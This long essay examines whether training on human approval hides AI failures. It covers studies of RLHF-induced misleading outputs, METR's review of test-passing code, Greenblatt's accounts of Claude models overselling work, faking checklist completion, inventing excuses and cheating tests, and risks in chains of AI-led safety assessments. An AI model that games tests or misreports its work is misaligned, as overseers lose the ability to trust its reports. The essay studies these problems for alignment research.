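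Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if trial and error can align AI, so researchers should concentrate on the possible worlds in which it fails. A commenter on the post called this argument structurally invalid because it treats iterative design as something that either works or fails. RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, the commenter said, so it can make iterative design work better without making it work perfectly. The commenter suggested that survival may depend on iterative design working above some threshold, in which case RLHF would help up to a point but be useless if the threshold was too high. The commenter tended to think RLHF would help enough if developers did not overuse it.

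Wentworth answered that, in worlds where trial and error works, companies will do it anyway. Customers see problems in AI products, engineers file bug reports, and firms collect the bad cases and train them away because that is one of the few easy fixes they have. Alignment researchers who work on RLHF would therefore add almost nothing. They could make a difference only if commercial correction fell just short of what was needed and a little more of it would be enough. He thought such worlds were too rare to matter.

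The commenter thought this again assumed away the middle of the range, where RLHF might succeed only because somebody had studied it in advance, or might fail but reveal some failures early enough for researchers to develop something better. Wentworth accepted that calling those cases unlikely was a substantive claim. He also put the probability that iterative design fails to align AGI close to 1, which is a much stronger claim than saying that RLHF hides some problems.

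Wentworth bases part of his case for that probability on a long quotation from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In Christiano's example, trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't show whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. A commenter found it odd that Wentworth relies so heavily on Christiano, who considers the effect far less important than Wentworth does.

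*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response from October 2025, asks whether a developer could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully iterate until it accepts correction everywhere. The paper describes itself as an unsatisfying meditation and predicts that an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail.

The commenter seems right that success is a matter of degree. In the invented example, correction reduces the true number of failures even when half of the obvious ones become subtle. But the number of unnoticed failures may rise at the same time. Whether a developer should be reassured therefore depends on how often real training turns an obvious failure into a subtle one, which researchers can study.

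### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to detect what they called U-sophistry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. U-sophistry occurs when a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without getting better at the task. The U stands for "unintended", because the developers did not set out to produce a misleading model. The researchers trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

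One of Wen and colleagues' two tasks was reading comprehension. The model read passages of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), each with a question and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. They tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other, more general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage.

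The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had often judged a program by two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

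Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions at random for each task. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong work accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
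| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the model's work more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. Its failures also became more convincing. On the programming task, the share that evaluators detected fell from about 70 to 52 per cent, even counting an unsure evaluator as having noticed. In the first invented example, mistakes became harder to spot on average because training removed the obvious ones. That can't explain the drop here, because the figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

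The evaluators seem to have put as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the mistakes more misleading.

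The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. The trained model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more believable. On the programming task, the trained model tended to write tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's, yet it was the only one of the two to pass every test the evaluators wrote.

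Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly in earlier research on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when its prompt contained a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. This weakens the hope that interpretability tools built to catch deliberate misbehaviour will also catch apparent-success-seeking, although one failed method doesn't show that the task is impossible. The probe may have failed because the model didn't internally represent its programs as wrong.

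### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of them. They had planned to build on the experiment but became suspicious when each model they trained chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

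On the reading task, the reward model had no access to the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model in training received only the opening of the passage. According to an analysis by GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model could therefore learn to argue persuasively even though it usually had no way to learn to answer correctly.

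Chandna and colleagues reproduced the automated part of the result using the original code. Reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

This is strong evidence against treating the reading result as typical of competent RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human study. They also overstate the role of the missing text when they say it entirely caused the effect. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the earlier combination of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the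 revised prompts must therefore account for at least some of the difference.

The programming result has held up better. The training setup truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The main weakness is that there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, but the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

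Wen's team replied that the reward model's lack of information was part of the design, because people in a hurry can't check an answer against a long text. That is realistic enough, since their own evaluators had three minutes for several thousand words, and the tenant with the forty-page lease had a similar problem. But their reply doesn't explain why the model in training should also lack the text, when the tenant gives the chatbot the whole lease.

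In the experiment closest to the tenant's situation, the model would see the full text and the judge would not. Neither group reports running it. Wen and colleagues withheld most of the text from the model and all of it from the reward model, while Chandna and colleagues either gave the full text to both or restricted both. Chandna and colleagues' improved setup shows that RLHF can teach a model to be right when the judge has enough information to recognise a right answer. It can't show what happens when the model could do the work properly but the judge can't tell whether it has.

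### Other results

Some later work accepted the original findings without these qualifications. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward alter a model's behaviour, contrasts the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. It argues that the model jumped to a persuasive style that was optimal for the flawed reward. Both figures come from the setting where Chandna and colleagues no longer found the effect after their changes, so they are weak support for a general theory.

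*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers more independent evidence. It compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase from the baseline. All four kinds of misleading language also became substantially more common on Marketplace, one of the paper's benchmarks.

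The results fit Wentworth's account, since ratings improved while the responses became less trustworthy. But they don't show whether RLHF turned obvious failures into subtle ones, because a vague or unsupported claim can appear in an otherwise correct answer. Finding out would require tracking what happened to particular failures.

There is better evidence that the basic incentive is real. Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback can clearly encourage models to mislead people in theory, and that this has already happened in products whose developers trained on feedback from users. The GPT-4o update was arguably one such case. They question how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where annotators give the feedback. An annotator working from instructions may have less reason than a user to reward a pleasant answer, though annotators can also miss mistakes.

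*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) investigates when preference data bias a reward model and so change the trained model's behavior, focusing on uncritical agreement. It suggests that its analysis could help developers audit their reward models and feedback collection methods. If so, developers could look for part of the problem before training by checking whether raters often prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user to a correct one that doesn't.

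Together, these results make it likely that RLHF sometimes hides failures as well as fixing them, but they give no reliable estimate of how often. The studies also compare models before and after a single course of training, so the effect of several deployment cycles, each responding to what people noticed in the last, is still largely inferred.

### Measuring which effect is larger

To find out what became of the failures it corrected, a developer could collect requests on which the old model failed obviously and the new one appears to succeed, then have someone check the new answers closely. In the example of the 1,000 pieces of work, the first round of correction removes 48 obvious failures. If those failures disappear, close checks of 20 of the corrected answers should turn up about 2 failures, since the model fails subtly on about a tenth of all work. If half become subtle, the checks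 should turn up about 10. The difference between 2 and 10 is much clearer than the difference between 46 reports and 48.

The developer should test the corrected model on new requests similar to the old ones, in case it has learned the right answers only to the old ones. The people checking its answers also need enough time and knowledge to find subtle failures. If they are no better at this than the original evaluators, a correction that hides failures will look as successful as one that fixes them.

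A developer could also repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison on tasks with known answers. The developer would take the questions that both the old and the new model got wrong, show the answers to evaluators who don't know which model wrote them, and compare how often they accept each model's mistakes. If they accept the new model's mistakes more often, its failures have become harder to see. Measuring the detection rate across all failures would not be enough, because that rate also falls when obvious failures disappear and the remaining ones are no subtler than before.

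Planting known errors in the work would show whether the evaluators themselves have changed. If they catch fewer of the same planted errors than they did a year ago, they may have become less careful or more trusting. If they catch just as many but accept more of the model's own mistakes, the model has probably changed. This comparison requires using the same planted errors in each round, though evaluators who have seen them before may start to recognise them.

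Each of these methods tracks only part of the change. Close expert review of a random sample could estimate the total number of failures directly and distinguish 105 failures per 1,000 pieces of work from 147. The developer could then use the number of reports to calculate how many failures go unnoticed. If unnoticed failures rise from one model to the next while reports fall, correction has hidden more failures than it has fixed.

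## Evidence of unnoticed quality failures in current models

Close review of a model's work takes a lot of expert time, and researchers have published results for only a few kinds of task. In the clearest measurement, roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. For tasks that no test can check, the most detailed evidence is one researcher's account of his own work with Claude.

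### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt gave this account in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It reports impressions from his own experience and from conversations with other users, rather than a systematic count of failures. Most of it concerns Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Greenblatt found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when a reader could not easily tell whether those parts were done. Their final reports often contained a long list of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, and omitted or played down what was unfinished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

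Once, he had a model set up some new development machines by running an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the model told him the job was done, and he discovered the problem only when he started to use the machines. Another time, he wanted a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, and the model's first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It pointed out the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

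Greenblatt's most detailed example comes from software engineering. Asynchronous, or "async", code can do other work while it waits for an operation, such as a download, to finish. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model first wrote a plan in which it listed the changes and noted that they should be tested.

The model then wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which a reader could easily take for a cautious engineering decision.

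Greenblatt ran a spot check and found that things didn't work. When he asked how the new code worked, the model did not mention what was missing. It acknowledged that it had not implemented the conversion only when he asked about that directly. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions and use async everywhere. It did part of this and again failed to mention the rest. He had to prompt it several more times to check whether it had finished.

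The failure got past both the tests and the written report, so Greenblatt would have accepted the work if he had relied on either.

He tried hard to prevent such omissions. He gave the models a checklist and set up the software so that a model could stop only after writing a sentence confirming that it had completed the checklist. Models sometimes wrote the sentence without having completed it, and sometimes excused unfinished work by citing time constraints that did not exist. His final arrangement mostly solved the problem for Opus 4.5, but made the work slower and more bloated.

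Greenblatt warns that his use of these models is unusual, because he often gives them tasks near the limit of their ability and leaves them to run unsupervised for long periods. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to meet these problems much less often. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding product, Codex, oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly unfinished than Opus 4.5, mostly, he thinks, because it can handle more text at once. He also saw it cheat much more, but he couldn't compare the two cleanly because he had begun giving it harder tasks at about the same time.

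### Replies from laboratory staff and other users

An employee of an AI laboratory who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned" commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The employee already knew that models behaved in the ways Greenblatt described but had thought this was rarer, and concluded that his methods brought out the behaviour more reliably than most uses they had seen. The employee later added that they had probably also underestimated how much it mattered.

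The employee objected that Greenblatt had left out the good news. A few years earlier, it had seemed plausible that models this capable would pursue harmful goals across many situations, undermine oversight, or deliberately cover up their mistakes. The employee saw no sign that current models do these things. Their faults come from learned rules of thumb, which the employee considered easier to detect and measure. Another commenter broadly agreed and thought developers were making progress, but too slowly to keep up with the growing use of AI where the stakes are high.

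The first point is persuasive when the comparison is with deliberate concealment, since a model that isn't trying to hide an omission will often reveal it when questioned. However, this only helps if someone thinks to ask. The employee also did not treat the problem as minor, and does not consider current models aligned enough to automate alignment research.

A programmer in the same discussion reported similar problems to Greenblatt's. Several times a week, Opus 4.6 would break a test and then claim, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. It had also never finished a conversion that involved more than about 100 places in the code, and it never said that the work was incomplete. This report makes it less likely that the async case was a fluke, though people with bad experiences are probably more likely to comment.

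There was also some evidence of improvement. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the essay appeared, and one commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks. At least a month before the essay, the commenter had heard from a supplier of training environments that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of the behaviour. If so, the feedback loop was working, but unfinished work is among the easier failures for a programmer to notice.

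### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured the evaluation gap for code more carefully. For its paper *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes that become part of the software when merged. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues whose solutions an automatic grader checks by running tests. Of the 296, 265 had passed the grader's tests.

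The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They decided whether they would accept it and gave their main reason for any rejection. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study provides no direct evidence about models released after September 2025.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent.

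Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if a maintainer considered it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and found a similar gap.

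Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which users of the software might never notice. Others were more serious because the change broke another part of the program or did not solve the original problem. The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its changes passed without properly solving the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

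The models were at some disadvantage because they had only one attempt and received no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Other conditions favored the models. METR removed stray debugging files from their work and asked maintainers to ignore whether a change included its own tests. The maintainers also knew that the changes had passed the automatic grader, which may have made them more trusting.

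It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's, but when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives more detail about what tests overlook. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff, rather than maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was acceptable as it stood.

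| Fault | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four changes are far too few to give reliable percentages, and both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software. Still, the tests seem to have separated working code from broken code fairly well while giving almost no information about the other faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a change that had passed the tests up to an acceptable standard, about a third of the time the original human author had needed for the whole task.

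In a well-run project, a competent maintainer would catch most of these faults during normal work. The faults matter more where automatic tests are the only check, for instance when someone who can't read code asks a model to build an app, or when a developer trains a model by rewarding it only for passing tests.

### Research judged by people who had studied the same question

Research is harder to check than code, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found unusually well-qualified judges for it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and carry out long tasks on its own. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The results are expert measurements, but they cover only two papers.

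One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of prediction model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software bug. Of the eleven collaborators who were asked about this beforehand and answered, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas were also similar to the original authors' ideas.

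Their judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration, but after five hours it settled on the first method it had tried, which had shown some basic positive results. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

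This combination of good engineering and poor judgement may arise because crashes are easier to notice than bad research decisions. An agent sees an error message when its program crashes and can try again, but nothing alerts the agent, or a reader who sees only the finished paper, when it abandons a good idea after an inadequate experiment.

These failures were partly noticed. Each agent could send its draft to another copy of the model for review, and in fifteen rounds of revision that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the problems the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer was perceptive or would have rejected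 any paper.

The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the results are probably not specific to Claude or its software. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### False claims on impossible tasks

Developers do not need expert judges when they give a model an impossible task, since any claim to have completed it must be false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites two such results from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29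 per cent of samples.

These two measurements count different things. A model might rig a test and then admit it, or leave the test alone and claim success anyway, so they do not show which model is more honest. Greenblatt cites a third figure, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when its instructions clearly forbade it. He found this somewhat alarming because the rate was no better than that of earlier models, and he assumed Anthropic had been trying to improve it.

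Impossible tasks probably exaggerate how often models make false claims in ordinary use, because most requests can be met honestly. Williams and colleagues' graders found GPT-5.4 misrepresenting its completed work in real replies at roughly a hundredth of GPT-5.5's rate on impossible tasks. Some of the difference may come from false claims the graders missed, from comparing different models, or from counting false claims in different ways. Neither figure gives the rate on difficult but possible tasks, such as Greenblatt's, where a model is more likely to fall short and a reader may not know whether the task could be done.

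### Inability or a learned aim

As with the lease summary, when a developer does notice incomplete work, the right correction depends on whether the model was unable to do the work or had learned to make it look finished.

Greenblatt suspects that apparent-success-seeking explains much of what he saw and occurs across many kinds of task. He thinks it comes mostly from a mix of habits that earned rewards on tasks graders could not check properly, rather than from a single coherent goal, and he does not regard it as sabotage. He says that he is guessing, and that in many of his examples he cannot tell how much of the problem came from a lack of ability.

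The async case contains evidence for both. The model failed to convert everything even after Greenblatt told it exactly what to do, which suggests that the task was hard for it. But it reported that the conversion was incomplete as soon as he asked, so the misleading report can't have come from an inability to tell that work remained.

Greenblatt found that models usually admitted omissions when asked about them. Such an admission shows that the model can recognise the omission when asked, but not that it had recognised it when it wrote the report, because the question may have led it to check for the first time. It also doesn't show that the model could have done the missing work.

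A direct question can also bias the answer. Greenblatt noticed that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes assumed there must be one, and once it repeatedly asked him where it was. A researcher could account for this by asking the same question about finished work. Suppose a model reports leaving something out in 90 of 100 unfinished tasks. If it reports the same for only 5 of 100 finished tasks, it can evidently tell them apart, but if it does so for 80, it is mostly agreeing with the question.

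Models' explanations of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than their admissions. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 about the time constraints it had invented, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that it has enough insight into its own workings to make this explanation much more informative than the opinion of another model that had read the same record.

Models also do not always disclose their errors. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, used Claude to help write a theoretical physics paper and found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. After several rounds of corrections, he asked it to double-check for mistakes, and it found none. He then discovered that it had dropped one of the uncertainties he had asked it to show on a graph, because it judged the values too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look better. One commenter on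 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quoted a case from the Claude Opus 4.7 system card in which Mythos Preview had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. Anthropic took its examples from various versions of the model, not necessarily the one it released.

A more informative test would keep the task the same and change what the model expects people to check. A researcher could give a model the async conversion twice, listing every required part both times but saying only once that an engineer will inspect each part. If the model completes the work only when it expects the inspection, it was able to do it all along. If it fails equally often either way, inability is the better explanation. The head of an AI security company wrote in the same discussion that a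 large part of the company's job was to give models the strong impression that people could check every aspect of their work. This suggests that expectations matter, but the commenter didn't report a comparison.

If a model can't judge its own work, its reports should sometimes be too negative. Greenblatt almost never saw a model report that it might have done a poor job, which is hard to explain by inability alone. However, the model might just write confidently by default, whatever the quality of its work.

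The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues behaved differently. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments did not support them. When they first submitted their papers, they disclosed that their own reviewer had rated the papers a "Weak Reject". Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result resembled reward hacking, but a model trying to look successful would be unlikely to write such heavily hedged papers. The agents used a later version of Claude and received regular criticism, so the experiment doesn't contradict Greenblatt's account, but it does show that a model can produce poor research while reporting it fairly honestly.

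A commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggested that inability might be a more serious safety problem than overselling because it is harder to see. Users notice overselling even on fairly easy tasks, and they complain about it. A model that stopped overselling might still be unable to solve hard alignment problems, and might produce solutions that look right to both people and the model. Asking the model whether its work was complete would not help, because its answer would be sincere but wrong.

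### Failures that nobody has found

Someone noticed each of the failures described so far. Greenblatt ran the code, maintainers read the changes, and the original authors knew their subjects well enough to see what was wrong with the agents' papers. The studies therefore show what one kind of review misses and a better kind catches, but can't reveal failures that both miss.

Suppose 100 changes pass the automatic tests and the maintainers accept 50 of them. If 10 of those 50 contain a fault that no maintainer would recognise, the study will count all 10 as successes. The true number of bad changes could also be lower than the 50 rejected, because maintainers sometimes reject good work. In METR's study, they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

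This problem is probably worse for Greenblatt's evidence. He believes models mislead people most on the tasks that are hardest to check, and he is most likely to be misled on those tasks too. Nearly all of his detailed examples come from software and data, where he could run or inspect the work. He says models seem to barely try on conceptual and written work, but he has less evidence for that claim, perhaps because such work has no test as clear as whether a program runs.

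Selection can also make models look better than they are. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only those that were accepted. Even an honest count of acceptances would be hard to interpret. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

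Testing models on impossible tasks partly avoids this problem, because the testers know in advance that every claim of success is false and don't need to recognise the mistake. But this works only for tasks that can't be done. For real research or legal advice, there may be nobody who knows the right answer beforehand, and these figures all leave out any mistake that the best available expert would also make.

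## Whether unnoticed failures carry over to more capable models

Many unnoticed failures do no lasting harm. If a chatbot leaves a deadline out of a lease summary because it loses track of long documents, a successor that handles them better may include the deadline, even though nobody reported the omission. Potts and Sudhof found that newer models failed much less often on old ChatGPT requests, although users had given no overt sign of most of the original failures.

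A habit learned from graders may be harder to remove, because the next model's training may reward it again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites research in which misaligned behaviour persisted through standard alignment training.

The most worrying failures are in work that developers use to build or judge the next model. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a test of other models' honesty. The test includes only questions where a model would gain nothing by lying, and the reviewers don't notice. The next model passes. The test seems to work, so the developer keeps it and asks the new model to write more like it. Greater capability alone won't correct this mistake, because the flaw is in the test.

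Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives a small example of bad work passing from one AI to another. He had several runs attempt a task with a numerical score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging model did not flag this clearly, and Greenblatt wasted time having it combine and tune the results, although it told him about the cheating as soon as he asked.

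### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues consider what could happen if developers relied on such work at every step in a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and human researchers work together to align Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the team assessing Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The hope is that if each step is small, the current team will always be able to align the next agent.

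The concern is that the team fails to align the next agent but believes it has succeeded. The argument assumes that the first agent is not scheming, and it leaves out deliberate sabotage. It also leaves out the case where the team knows it cannot find a way to align the next agent, since the developer could then stop.

Unnoticed failures could carry over to more capable models because nobody can measure the alignment of a powerful agent directly. A developer can't safely test the agent by giving it a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Capabilities are easier to measure, because a developer can usually change the training and see whether a benchmark score goes up.

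Even routine alignment work involves judgement. An agent that red-teams a model must decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret what the model did. At first, people would set the targets and put together the final assessment. Later, agents would propose the measures and write more and more of the assessments, and people would be in roughly the position of a funding body that reads reports from the scientists it supports.

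Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment of that agent must also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An entirely honest agent could still fail this part of the assessment, because its research might be too hard to evaluate.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch.

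The best-supported reason that unnoticed failures might carry over to more capable models is that training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes people are least likely to notice, as the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggested.

AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Models can also sometimes recognise an author from clues too subtle for a human reader, so a model could still recognise a test that had a better file name. Some strange mistakes are easy to notice, though, and anyone who looked at "scheming_test.py" would see the problem.

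Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it. This means more mistakes in total, and reviewers with a large backlog will probably check each study less carefully. And if agents eventually work on aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, their arguments may use concepts that no reviewer can follow. This last reason is the most speculative and applies least to current models.

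Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research, but they do not measure whether it does. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because the human experts recognised poor work, but a developer won't usually have reviewers who have already studied the same question.

### Ten favourable studies that share an assumption

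An assessment can be badly wrong even if reviewers have found every mistake in the studies behind it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be misleading in the same way.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each study has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the agent is safe, and a 0.3 probability if it is not. One favourable result then supports "safe" by 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. If the ten studies are independent, the developer can multiply these ratios:

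3¹⁰ = 59,049

Ten favourable results therefore support "safe" over "unsafe" by 59,049 to 1. A developer who initially thought the two equally likely would now put the chance that the agent is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the studies cannot distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one, and each has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result either way. For a safe agent, the probability of ten favourable results is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. For an unsafe agent, it is

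(0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349

The ten results now support "safe" by only about 10 to 1. The same developer should put the chance that the agent is unsafe at 1 in 11. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

| Favourable studies | Support for "safe" if independent | Support for "safe" if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
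| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

More studies of the same kind would be almost useless, because no number of them can raise the support above 10 to 1. The ten favourable results are also about twice as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true, so they should raise the developer's estimate of the chance that it is false from 10 to about 18 per cent.

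The developer could get stronger evidence by using studies that rest on different assumptions. Suppose five studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the two assumptions are independent, the ten studies support "safe" by about 93 to 1. Testing a shared assumption also helps. If further work reduced the chance that it was false from 10 to 1 per cent, the original ten studies would support "safe" by about 100 to 1.

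Both remedies require the developer to know which assumptions the studies share. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others are harder to spot, especially if copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots, wrote all the papers. Human reviewers also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues warn too that the connections between studies can change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

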